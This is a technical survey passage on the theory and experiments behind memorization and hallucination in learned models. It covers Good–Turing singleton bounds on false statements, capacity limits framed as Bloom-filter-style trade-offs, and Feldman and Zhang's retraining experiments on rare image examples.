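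Low excess memorization does not guarantee privacy either. If ten independent pages give a woman's home address, the address counts as a fact about the source, and a model can store it without any excess memorization. With more mentions of a birthday, a model can discard each page's wording and misprints, but it still has to store the date.

### How far the proofs reach

The proofs assume that clusters are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. They believe weaker versions of the results would hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner can't tell them apart. In real text, the learner often can tell them apart, because a model that has read thousands of other obituaries has good reason to expect that funeral times won't matter later.

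The link to language models is also unproven. Feldman and colleagues argue that a language model represents similar contexts as nearby points and that many of the resulting clusters are rare, so predicting the next word involves many small problems like the ones they analyze. They use bell-shaped clusters as a standard model and acknowledge that real clusters may not have a simple form.

Brown and colleagues also fit their tasks to the number of training examples and consider only nearly optimal learners, as *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models* (2022) notes. That paper removes both restrictions, but its lower bounds apply to the memory an algorithm uses while learning, and the finished model can be small.

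Research seems to conflict on whether accurate models must memorize training examples in convex optimization, where any local minimum of the error is also the global one. In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) construct problems where an adversary can use any accurate learner's model to identify a large share of the training examples. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) show how to compress such a model so that the adversary can no longer do this, and conclude that good generalization does not require memorization. In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) strengthen the underlying result. If a model reveals little about which examples it was trained on, an adversary that flags half of its training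 examples must flag nearly half of unseen examples about as often.

This does not contradict Brown and colleagues, because Sefidgaran and colleagues define generalization error as the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. A model that is equally bad on both has no gap, so preserving the gap does not show that the compressed model is still accurate.

Finally, the theorems measure how much information a model contains, but an outsider may not be able to extract it. To test this, Brown and colleagues trained two classifiers, a logistic regression model and a small neural network, on 500 synthetic strings. They tried to reconstruct singletons using only a cluster's label and the probabilities that the classifier gave for strings of their choice. The better of two simple attacks recovered every bit of the singletons from the logistic regression model and about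 98% from the neural network. The other attack got a third of the bits wrong on the logistic regression model, compared with half for random guessing, so the amount recovered depended heavily on the attack.

The network also stored the strings before it could use them to classify new examples. In one run, after about 750 of 2,000 training steps, an attacker could already recover nearly 90% of the singletons' bits, while the network still misclassified almost every new example from the singleton clusters.

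## Proofs that a calibrated language model states falsehoods about rare facts

A model cannot have memorized the birthday of someone who never appears in its training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often such people will come up, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention will be of someone new is the singleton rate, which is the share of mentions so far that are of people mentioned exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are singletons, about 20% of further mentions will be of people absent from the data.

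To see why, suppose the mentions are independent draws from one source and we draw one more. The person in the new mention is absent from the first 1,000 exactly when that person is a singleton among all 1,001. Every draw is equally likely to be a singleton, so the chance of a new person equals the expected singleton rate among 1,001 draws, which is almost the same as among 1,000. The argument works for any pattern of frequencies, and it explains why the singletons' share of mentions and the absent people's share of future questions are both about 17% in the Zipf corpus.

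The estimate is reliable for large samples. For a million mentions, the guarantee Kalai and Vempala use puts it within 0.7 percentage points of the true share at least 99% of the time. But the draws must be independent. If ten websites copied every obituary, the corpus would have no singletons, but just as many people would be missing from it.

Of the next 1,000 mentions in the example, about 200 concern absent people. A model that guessed a birthday for each of them would get about 199 wrong.

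### The bound of Kalai and Vempala

Kalai and Vempala turn this estimate into a lower bound on hallucination. They consider arbitrary statements, such as who ate what, where and when. Each training document contains at most one such statement, all of them are true, and the model generates documents without a prompt. In their simplest version, the following holds with at least 99% probability for any training algorithm:

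hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

The hallucination rate is the probability that a document sampled from the model contains a false statement, and n is the number of training documents.

The measure of miscalibration groups all possible statements by the approximate probability the model gives them. If a group contains 1,000 statements with a probability of one in a million each, those statements should together make up a thousandth of real text. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move for every group's total to match its share of real text. The measure uses statements rather than words because calibration on words guarantees little. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated word by word but mostly produced gibberish.

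The third term is proportional to the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones. It is negligible for lunches, because there are far more false combinations of person, dish, restaurant and day than true ones. Birthdays have only 364 false dates for each true one, so the term subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the bound is useless unless nearly every mention is a singleton. If the bound has to hold with only 90% probability instead of 99%, the deduction falls to about 8 points. The last term accounts for the error in the Good–Turing estimate and is 0.7 points for a million documents.

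The proof also assumes what Kalai and Vempala call regularity, which means that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and equally frequent on average. A relaxed version of this assumption allows some unevenness, but the proof then gives a weaker lower bound on how often the model states falsehoods.

Under these assumptions, a calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, or 20% in the example. The total can fall short if the model gives some seen and unseen statements the same probability, because calibration constrains only the average for that group. The shortfall is small because unseen statements far outnumber seen ones. The model has no way to distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and almost all of them are false, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

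The bound cannot be much higher for calibrated models in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct an almost perfectly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. It stores every training statement, then outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate and a random stored one otherwise. It is a poor language model despite its calibration, because it gives Einstein's birthday no more often than anyone else's.

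The bound applies to each type of fact separately. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once in the training data, about half of what a calibrated model generates about lunches should be false. Authors and indexes list most books and articles in several places, so references to them should have a low singleton rate. The bound therefore does not explain why models invent so many references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

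### Generating true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derive a more general bound in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their paper on why models hallucinate. They show that any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid. A calibrated model that misclassifies many statements must also generate many errors.

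The classifier faces a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the source of the training data, and half are false ones drawn at random. It accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the "is it valid?" test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often the source does.

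For example, a model has no information about the birthdays of a thousand people whom its training data never mention, so it spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 possible birthday statements. Each statement gets slightly less than the cutoff of 1 in 364,000, so the classifier rejects them all. This is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which both round to 99.73%.

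The proof treats statements above and below the cutoff separately. A false statement above the cutoff makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. The statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Below the cutoff, the classifier's mistakes are the true statements it rejects. Suppose such statements make up 20% of real text. They then make up 10% of the test, because only half of the test comes from real text. If δ is small, the model also produces statements below the cutoff about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these must be false, because there are only |V| true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

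Kalai and colleagues also explain why ordinary training should make δ small. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust a model to give real text as high a probability as possible. If the model produced statements above the cutoff too often or too rarely, scaling the probabilities of all those statements down or up would improve its predictions. So δ is near zero for a model that has reached a local optimum and is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

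Some models never err, and for these the miscalibration term, δ, cancels the bound. For example, a model that only recites its training data produces only true statements. If unseen statements make up 20% of real text, its classifier rejects all of them and err_iiv is 10%. But all of the model's output lies above the cutoff, compared with 80% of real text, so δ is 20 points and the bound falls to zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" also avoids errors, but its δ is close to 1.

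The theorem also covers errors that rarity doesn't cause. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it must complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" from "out of" alone. If the two openings are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, no matter how many examples it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor fit between model and task could also explain invented references. The singleton rate is a lower bound for only one cause of error, so a type of fact with few singletons can still have a high error rate.

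### Questions, and "I don't know" in the training data

People usually ask a model questions instead of sampling text from it, and a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to both. As in their definition of arbitrary facts, the answers to different questions are independent. The training data contain N examples, each of which gives either the correct answer to a question or "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that the data answer exactly once, and abstentions do not count as errors. With at least 99% probability,

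err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of false answers to any question. For birthdays, the term 2/|E| is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, instead of the 82 points in the earlier bound. The next term is large for small datasets, at about 12 points for a million examples, but only half a point for a billion. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must give a false date about 19% of the time or more.

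The central step of the proof uses the independence of the answers. The training data do not depend on the correct answer to a question whose answer never appears in them, so one can imagine choosing that answer after training. However the classifier labels the possible answers to that question, it will on average be wrong on half of the question's share of the test. Doubling the classifier's error rate therefore gives approximately the share of answered questions that are new, which the singleton rate estimates.

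A calibrated model reproduces the frequency of "I don't know" in its training data, which depends on what the writers knew rather than on what the model knows. Even many such examples therefore won't teach it to abstain whenever it lacks a fact. Suppose that in 70% of texts that raise the question of some obscure man's birthday, the writer gives the date, and in the other 30% the writer admits to not knowing it. A calibrated model that has learned these proportions but has never seen the date will abstain 30% of the time and make up a date the other 70%.

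### The errors concern absent people

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data. The theorem does not imply that the model gets those same facts wrong.

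The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that stores the answer to every question answered in the training data, including all the singletons, and gets them all right. For every other question, it abstains as often as abstentions occur in real text and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with high probability its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate. In the example with 1,000 mentions, it gives the right birthday for all 200 people mentioned once, and all its false dates are for people who don't appear in the training data.

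Feldman instead uses singletons to show what a learner gains by storing them. The Good–Turing method can also estimate this gain. The share of future questions about people mentioned once is approximately twice the number of people mentioned exactly twice, divided by the total number of mentions. In the Zipf corpus, about 2,000 people appear exactly twice, so the estimate is 4,000/50,000, or 8%, which matches the result of Feldman's formula.

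Memorizing rare facts reduces false statements, but even perfect memory doesn't help with the 17% of questions about people absent from the training data.

### Giving up calibration

The bounds apply to models that reproduce the frequencies of real text. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and point out that developers reduce it after pretraining, though the model loses some calibration. Kalai and colleagues also expect that a model that has learned not to hallucinate will be poorly calibrated in this sense.

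A model that says "I don't know" where obituaries give a date no longer matches the frequencies of real text, but it need not misjudge its own uncertainty. It can still assign each date a probability of 1/365, which is right given what it has seen. Predicting how an obituary will continue is a different task from telling a user someone's birthday. A model that answers the user by sampling from its predictions of obituary text will state dates it has no evidence for.

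As an illustration, Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less closely after further training. They note that the test measures the model's confidence in the given options, not how often it generates each statement. The measurements are therefore consistent with the theory but do not test it.

Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. If all the training data are true, a model can hallucinate only by producing something outside them. Das and Srivastava prove that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. For instance,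 if a model devotes 2% of its output to dates for people absent from its training data, nearly 2% of its output will be false.

Without the assumption about average frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually becomes uninformative, which left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not weaken as the corpus grows. A larger corpus can reduce the number of people absent from it, but a guess about anyone still absent is just as unreliable.

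The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is wrong for statements that follow from rules, such as comparisons of numbers. A model can therefore say new things truthfully if it limits them to statements of this kind and abstains on arbitrary facts it has not seen, such as dates.

### Whether enough data would make hallucination negligible

Xu and colleagues gave a different argument that hallucination is inevitable, proving that, for some sets of correct answers, every computable language model answers infinitely many questions wrongly. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept this result but point out that infinitely many questions can still have a tiny total probability. They prove that, with enough correct training data, the probability of hallucination can be as small as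 one likes.

The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses an algorithm called the Rote Memorizer, which stores the answer to each question in its training data and returns a blank for every other question. As the data grow, they eventually include nearly every question anyone is likely to ask. But the amount of data that guarantees this grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the proof requires even more examples. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth without making assumptions about language.

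This is compatible with the Good–Turing argument, because when the data cover nearly every question, singletons are rare and the bound is close to zero. The disagreement would matter only if real corpora covered nearly every question, and with long-tailed data they do not. Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that the training data are an accurate, independent sample from the real distribution. Suzuki and colleagues misdescribe it as applying when the two distributions differ, and set it aside for that reason.

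The proof by Suzuki and colleagues also understates how truthful the Rote Memorizer is, because it counts a blank as a hallucination unless a blank is an acceptable answer. If blanks counted as abstentions, the algorithm would never state a falsehood, however much or little training data it had, and more data would only let it answer more questions.

### Validity and breadth

A model that says only "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it isn't much use. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies whether a model can avoid hallucination (consistency) and still be able to produce everything that is true (breadth). It treats the model as a learner that receives a growing sample of valid strings from an unknown language, one of a possibly infinite list of candidates. The learner should eventually produce only valid strings and be able to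 produce every valid string it has not yet seen.

Suppose the valid strings are the whole numbers, with at most one number left out. If one number is invalid, a learner that may output any number will never rule it out. The learner can instead avoid the smallest number it has not yet seen. If a number is invalid, the learner will eventually have seen every smaller one, and from then on it avoids only the invalid number. But if all numbers are valid, it always avoids some valid number. The sample never proves that a missing number is invalid, because the number may not have come up yet.

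Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown that, for any such list of candidate languages, some algorithm eventually produces only valid new strings, although it may not be able to produce all of them. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most lists of interest, no model in a large class that includes next-word predictors can eventually produce every valid string and no invalid ones. Checking which strings such a model can produce would reveal the language, and classical results show that, for these lists, no learner can identify the language from valid examples alone.

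How severe the conflict is depends on how breadth is measured. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei find that a learner can eventually avoid all errors and still cover nearly the whole language, if breadth is the average share of strings covered when they are taken in a fixed order. If breadth is instead measured separately in each part of the language, some lists force the learner to leave arbitrarily large gaps. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that algorithms can handle additional lists if they are allowed to make infinitely many errors, even if those errors make up a vanishing share of the output.

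The conflict also disappears if the learner receives invalid strings labeled as such. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that both properties are then achievable for every list of candidates, and suggest that human feedback after pretraining can provide such labeled strings. This is unlikely to help much with birthdays, because telling a model that a woman was not born on 15 June still leaves 364 dates. The theorem also does not cover birthdays if there are infinitely many people, because no list can contain every possible way of assigning one of 365 dates to each person.

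*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) proves that a suitably balanced generator with a low hallucination rate and high breadth must have learned a close approximation of the true distribution. For arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of people absent from the training data, the model would have to produce the true dates and hardly any false ones, which requires information it cannot have. It can abstain and lose breadth, or keep breadth by giving every date some probability and be wrong 364 times in 365.

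The results on validity and breadth therefore support the same conclusion as the Good–Turing argument, though they don't provide a rate. In the example with 1,000 mentions, about 200 of the next 1,000 questions concern absent people, and without another source of information a model will answer about one of them correctly. Better training on the same data can't change that. The model could avoid the 199 false dates by abstaining on all 200 questions. The memorizing model in the supplement could do this without error, but a real model has limited storage.

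## Proofs about models with too little capacity for the facts they have seen

Even if a corpus gave everyone's birthday, a model with too little storage would get some wrong. Wang and colleagues distinguish errors on facts the training data never covered from errors on facts the model saw but stored too coarsely. The singleton bound concerns the first kind. Two other papers from 2026 work out what the best possible model does about the second, for instance when it has only half of the 8.5 bits each birthday requires.

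### Facts as a membership test

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) starts from a long list of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a date. A small random subset is true, and the model sees all the true claims in training. It then has to score any claim on the list between 0 and 1 by how likely it is to be true. Everything outside the training data counts as false, so the model never has to guess about facts it has not seen. With unlimited storage, it could store every true claim and make no errors, so any errors must come from a lack of storage.

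Computer scientists have long studied this problem because programs often need to check whether an item is on a list without storing the whole list. The best-known solution is the Bloom filter, which dates from 1970. A simpler method shows the principle. For each person, the program stores a code from 1 to 20, which a scrambling function computes from their birthday. To check a date, the program computes that date's code and compares it with the stored one. The code takes 4.3 bits instead of the 8.5 needed to store the birthday itself. The right date always matches, but about one in 20 of the wrong dates, or 18 of the 364, also match by chance.

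Such a filter never rejects a true claim, so its only errors are accepting false ones. Carter and colleagues proved in 1978 that, when true claims are rare, a filter that accepts every true claim and a share β of the false ones needs at least log₂(1/β) bits per true claim. This minimum does not depend on how many false claims there are. Storing 10,000 random 13-digit numbers exactly takes about 31 bits each, but a filter that accepts 5% of false numbers needs only 4.3 bits each, however long the numbers are.

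The opposite kind of filter would forget some true claims but never accept a false one. Guo and Li show that the storage it needs per fact grows without limit as the list of plausible claims grows, unless the filter rejects everything. With little storage and a very long list, accepting some falsehoods therefore takes much less space than ruling them all out.

### Why the best scores put some falsehoods level with the facts

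Guo and Li study models that score claims, and they measure error by log loss, the standard penalty in training, which is −ln(score) for a true claim and −ln(1 − score) for a false one. They prove that, in the limit of very rare facts, the optimal model with limited storage gives every true claim the same score. It gives most false claims a score of 0 and the rest exactly the same score as the facts. The share of false claims that get the facts' score depends only on storage, and with 4.3 bits per fact it is 5%. A model could instead express its uncertainty by giving doubtful claims middling scores, but it would then have a higher log loss for the same storage.

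A stricter threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold that blocks these falsehoods also blocks every fact.

The theorem explains why a model gives some false claims the same score as facts, but how high that score is depends on how training weights true and false claims. If the true claims together get the same weight as the false claims together, the best shared score with 4.3 bits per fact is about 95%. This is well calibrated for a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. But if someone checks all 365 dates for one person, about 19 dates get 95%, and only one is right. If training weights claims by their actual proportions, 1 true date to 364 false ones, the shared score falls to about 5%.

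Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters among random false strings. Many false strings scored near zero, but a visible group scored as high as the true ones. Given their error rates, the networks used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. Giving true strings more weight in training improved recall but sharply increased false acceptances. It also reduced the information stored per string, for example from 1.8 to 1.6 bits in one pair of runs.

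They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. These runs came within 14–22% of the minimum. The model's earlier training sped up learning but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off, even for ISBNs, whose prefixes follow a pattern. In all these experiments, the training data included false claims labeled as false, and the model's only task was to score claims. Real networks can therefore come close to the theoretical optimum on this task, but the experiments don't establish that ordinary training on text leads to the same scores.

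### The trade-off between recall and falsehoods

In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu and colleagues use the same setting and state the trade-off as a single formula:

β ≥ exp(−(R + h(α))/α)

Here α is the share of true claims that the model accepts (its recall) and β is the share of false claims that it accepts. R is the information per fact, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), that the model's scores carry about which claims are true. R cannot exceed what the model has stored. The last term, h(α) = −α ln α − (1−α) ln(1−α), is the binary entropy, which is zero at full recall and at most 0.69.

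A counting argument gives the result for full recall. Suppose a model accepts L of N claims, including all the true ones. Someone with the model but not the training data still has to find the true claims among those L, so the model has narrowed the search by a factor of about N/L for each fact, which takes ln(N/L) nats. When true claims are very rare, L/N is almost equal to β, so R must be at least ln(1/β).

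With R = 3 nats, or 4.3 bits, full recall forces β to be at least e⁻³, or about 5%. For birthdays, that means about 18 wrong dates accepted per person, as with the 20 codes. The formula gives these minimum values of β:

| Share of facts recalled | R = 1 nat | R = 3 nats | R = 6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 23% | 2.5% | 0.09% |
| 75% | 12% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.06% | 0.00015% |

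If a model with 3 nats per fact has to recall only half the facts, the floor falls from 5% to about 0.06%. Part of this gain comes from concentrating the storage on fewer facts. If the half were fixed in advance, the model would have 6 nats for each fact and the floor would be 0.25%. The remaining factor of four comes from letting the model drop whichever facts are hardest to fit. Guo and Li describe a filter that reaches this limit by searching for a code that fits the required share of the facts, but the search is too slow for practical use.

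### What changes when the alternatives are few

The formula is exact in the limit where true claims are a vanishing share of all plausible ones. One date in 365 is not rare enough for that, so the birthday figures are only illustrative. The error is small at full recall, where a version of the bound that Xu and colleagues derive for a finite number of claims gives about 17 wrong dates per person instead of 18.

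The formula is misleading for birthdays when a model recalls half of them. Storing one birthday exactly takes ln 365, or 5.9 nats. A model with an average of 3 nats per person could store 51% of the birthdays exactly and use a fixed rule to abstain on everyone else, so it would accept no wrong dates. If it had to name a date for everyone, it could be right at most 62% of the time, according to the standard formula for compressing equally likely answers, and would be wrong at least 38% of the time. Abstaining would therefore lower its accuracy by 11 percentage points.

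If questions may also concern people absent from the training data, the model must also store a record of known names. There are so many possible names that the limit for very rare facts is a good approximation here. If the model used 3 nats per name for this record and recognized every name it had seen, it would also mistake about 5% of unseen names for known ones, and it could then make up birthdays for those people. Limited storage can therefore cause errors about absent people that a model with perfect memory could avoid by abstaining.

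### Rules and facts compete for one budget

A language model also has to store grammar, arithmetic and other general knowledge. Xu and colleagues divide the information that a model holds about its training data into three parts:

I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; B | Θ) + I(W; K | Z)

W is the trained model and S is its training data. The first term is the information the model contains about the rules, Θ. The second is the information it contains about the arbitrary facts, B, beyond what follows from the rules. Z is the set of all true statements, and K records which of them appeared in training, so the third term is excess memorization.

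For example, suppose that Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol. These two arbitrary facts, together with the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother, imply that Carol is Alice's grandmother, so the model does not have to store that separately. Remembering whether the corpus stated it outright or only implied it would count as excess memorization, because that is a detail of the sample.

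Because the three parts add up to the total, information spent on one is unavailable to the others. For a model that recalls all n₁ arbitrary facts, Xu and colleagues prove that

β ≥ exp(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁)

when those facts are rare among the plausible claims. C is the total budget in nats, and C_rule is the least information that allows someone to recover the rules from the model with a given reliability. C_gen is the least excess memorization consistent with the gap between the model's error on training examples and its error on new ones.

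Suppose a model has a capacity of 4 million nats and has seen a million arbitrary facts. If it could use all its capacity for the facts, it would have 4 nats for each, and the floor would be 1.8%. If the rules take up a million nats, only 3 remain for each fact, and the floor rises to 5%, even with no excess memorization. The model could apply its rules perfectly to new cases and have no gap between training and test error, yet still accept 5% of false claims about arbitrary facts. Good generalization shows that a model has learned the rules and does not depend too much on its particular sample, but not that it has room for the facts.

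The theorem does not determine how training divides the model's capacity between rules and facts. Guo and Li argue that rules take priority because a rule improves far more predictions than any single fact, and they cite studies in which models learn common structure before rare facts. They add that regularization discourages storing both rare facts and noise.

Xu and colleagues also analyze a simple learner whose only parameter is the center of a bell curve, and which accepts claims close to that center. In one example, the arbitrary facts lie around 0 and the facts derived from rules lie around 2, each with a standard deviation of about 0.5. To accept 90% of both kinds, the learner must accept about 90% of the false candidates it generates, compared with 59% if it only had to cover the arbitrary facts. Changing the mixture of the two kinds in training moves the center but cannot bring the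 groups closer. Having a single parameter guarantees this conflict, so the example is weak evidence about large models.

Other work suggests that the competition eases when capacity is plentiful. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study learners whose training labels mostly follow a rule, while the rest (10% in one example) are random and unmarked. A good learner must apply the rule to new examples and reproduce the random labels it saw. A linear classifier cannot do both well at any strength of regularization, but one method equivalent to an extremely wide network reproduced the random labels almost perfectly and still applied the rule well. Even then, the regularization that works best for the rule can worsen recall of the random labels. In experiments with images, deeper networks that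 learned their own features reduced this conflict considerably.

### Facts with structure and models that can look things up

The bounds apply only to arbitrary facts, and Wang and colleagues find that models become overloaded later when the facts have structure. They also note that an optimal learner need not lose old facts when it sees new ones, since it can ignore the new ones, but in real networks new facts may interfere with old ones. Real models may therefore do worse than the bounds require.

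The trade-off also concerns one fixed set of scores, and a model that reasons before answering can produce better scores from the same parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that in models optimized for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had stored but could not give directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. Some errors that look like missing storage are failures of recall. Reasoning can raise R toward the amount of information the model has stored but, for arbitrary facts, not beyond it.

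A model that can search a register of births does not need to store 8.5 bits for each person. Guo and Li, and Xu and colleagues, both point to such retrieval as a way around the capacity limit. The model then has to find the right record and check that it concerns the right person, and Wang and colleagues expect this to be the new bottleneck.

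## Retraining experiments that remove rare examples

Researchers can test whether real models benefit from memorizing rare examples by deleting such examples, retraining, and counting the additional mistakes. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang ran the first direct test of this kind in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, using image classifiers that were standard in 2020. They used ImageNet and two easier datasets, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

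### Scoring every example with the same models

Feldman's definition of label memorization compares models trained with and without one example. Because training is random, a single pair of models gives a poor estimate. An estimate accurate to about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 runs per example, or about five million runs for 50,000 examples.

Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, so about 1,400 were trained on any given picture and about 600 were not. The difference in how often the two groups label the picture correctly estimates its memorization score. The same models provide a score for every other picture, with a typical error of at most about 0.05 according to the paper's error bound. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

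The models also provide a measure of influence, which is how much one training picture helps with one test picture:

infl = Pr[test picture correct when trained with the training picture] − Pr[test picture correct when trained without it]

Each model's training pictures are chosen at random, as in a randomized trial. If models trained with a particular picture differ from models trained without it by more than sampling noise can explain, the picture caused the difference.

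The estimated scores differ slightly from Feldman's original ones. If a picture has an exact duplicate in the dataset, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so its original score is close to zero. But the duplicate is also missing from 30% of the random subsets, which raises the estimated score to about 0.3. A picture with a moderate score can therefore be rare without being a singleton.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that was 720 times faster. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. They found 38 pictures with scores above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network, because most of the memorization had already happened in the earlier layers.

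### What the removals cost

About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of random pictures. The difference of 0.8 points is modest, equal to about 400 of the 50,000 test pictures.

The pictures with the highest scores include mislabeled and ambiguous ones as well as unusual but valid ones. Removing a wrong label probably does no harm, so the average loss per picture understates the loss from removing a useful one. The random set complicates the comparison too, because it contains about a third of the memorized pictures. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most of its other pictures are easy and contribute nothing, but this can't fully explain the result. If only memorized pictures mattered and their benefits added up, random removal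 would have lowered accuracy by only about 1.1 points. Pictures below the cutoff evidently matter too, at least when a third of the dataset is removed at once.

The long-tail theory also predicts that a memorized picture should help the model classify the few test pictures that resemble it. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test picture.

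| Collection | Pairs | Test pictures affected | Affected by only one training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

In all three collections, most of the affected test pictures depend on a single training picture. MNIST has very few such pairs because handwritten digits vary little and each digit has many examples, so it hardly has a long tail.

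Feldman and Zhang then removed the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and trained again. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This is stronger evidence than the ImageNet comparison, because removing about 2% of the data caused a substantial loss, nearly all of it on the affected pictures, as the theory predicts.

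Some of that loss may be an artifact of how the pictures were collected. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 are nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. Memorizing a picture helps more when the test set contains a near-copy of it than when the test pictures are new. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and the pictures in most of those pairs look alike but don't come from the same series.

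### Limiting memorization without removing examples

Deleting a picture removes everything a model could have learned from it, whereas Feldman's theorem concerns a learner that sees an example but fails to fit its label. Regularization experiments come closer to the theorem's setting because they keep the data and make memorization harder. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) used such experiments in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* to argue that regularization can hinder memorization of noise without hurting performance on real data.

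They also found that networks learn simple patterns first. After one pass through the data, 100 networks with different random starting points tended to get the same real pictures right. Pictures of pure noise were all about equally hard. This is consistent with Feldman, since a network can learn the common patterns first and memorize the exceptions later.

Feldman replied that the regularized networks still fitted nearly all their real training labels. He and Zhang add that Arpit and colleagues used "memorization" to mean fitting an entire randomly labeled dataset, and that even the regularized networks memorized a significant share of the random labels. A network that cannot store tens of thousands of random labels may still be able to store the exceptions in real data.

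One of Arpit and colleagues' own results favors Feldman's view. When they replaced some MNIST training pictures with noise, they needed a larger network to get the best accuracy on new pictures, whereas classical theory implies that a smaller one would do better. They suggest that the larger network has enough capacity to fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned about real digits.

The addition experiment by Zhou and colleagues, published at ICLR 2026, varies memorization more directly. Without regularization, networks that processed each image separately had a test loss between 0.14 and 0.18 on new sums containing two of the ten characters seen only once. Strong regularization raised the training loss only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but raised the test loss on these sums to between 0.64 and 2.87.

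Networks that processed all three images together had a test loss of about 23 with or without regularization, so memorizing the characters did not help them. The test was also fairly easy because it reused the exact character images from training. The successful networks had to store ten images and add, but not recognize a character in someone else's handwriting. Regularization this strong may have done damage unrelated to memorization.

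### Tests on text

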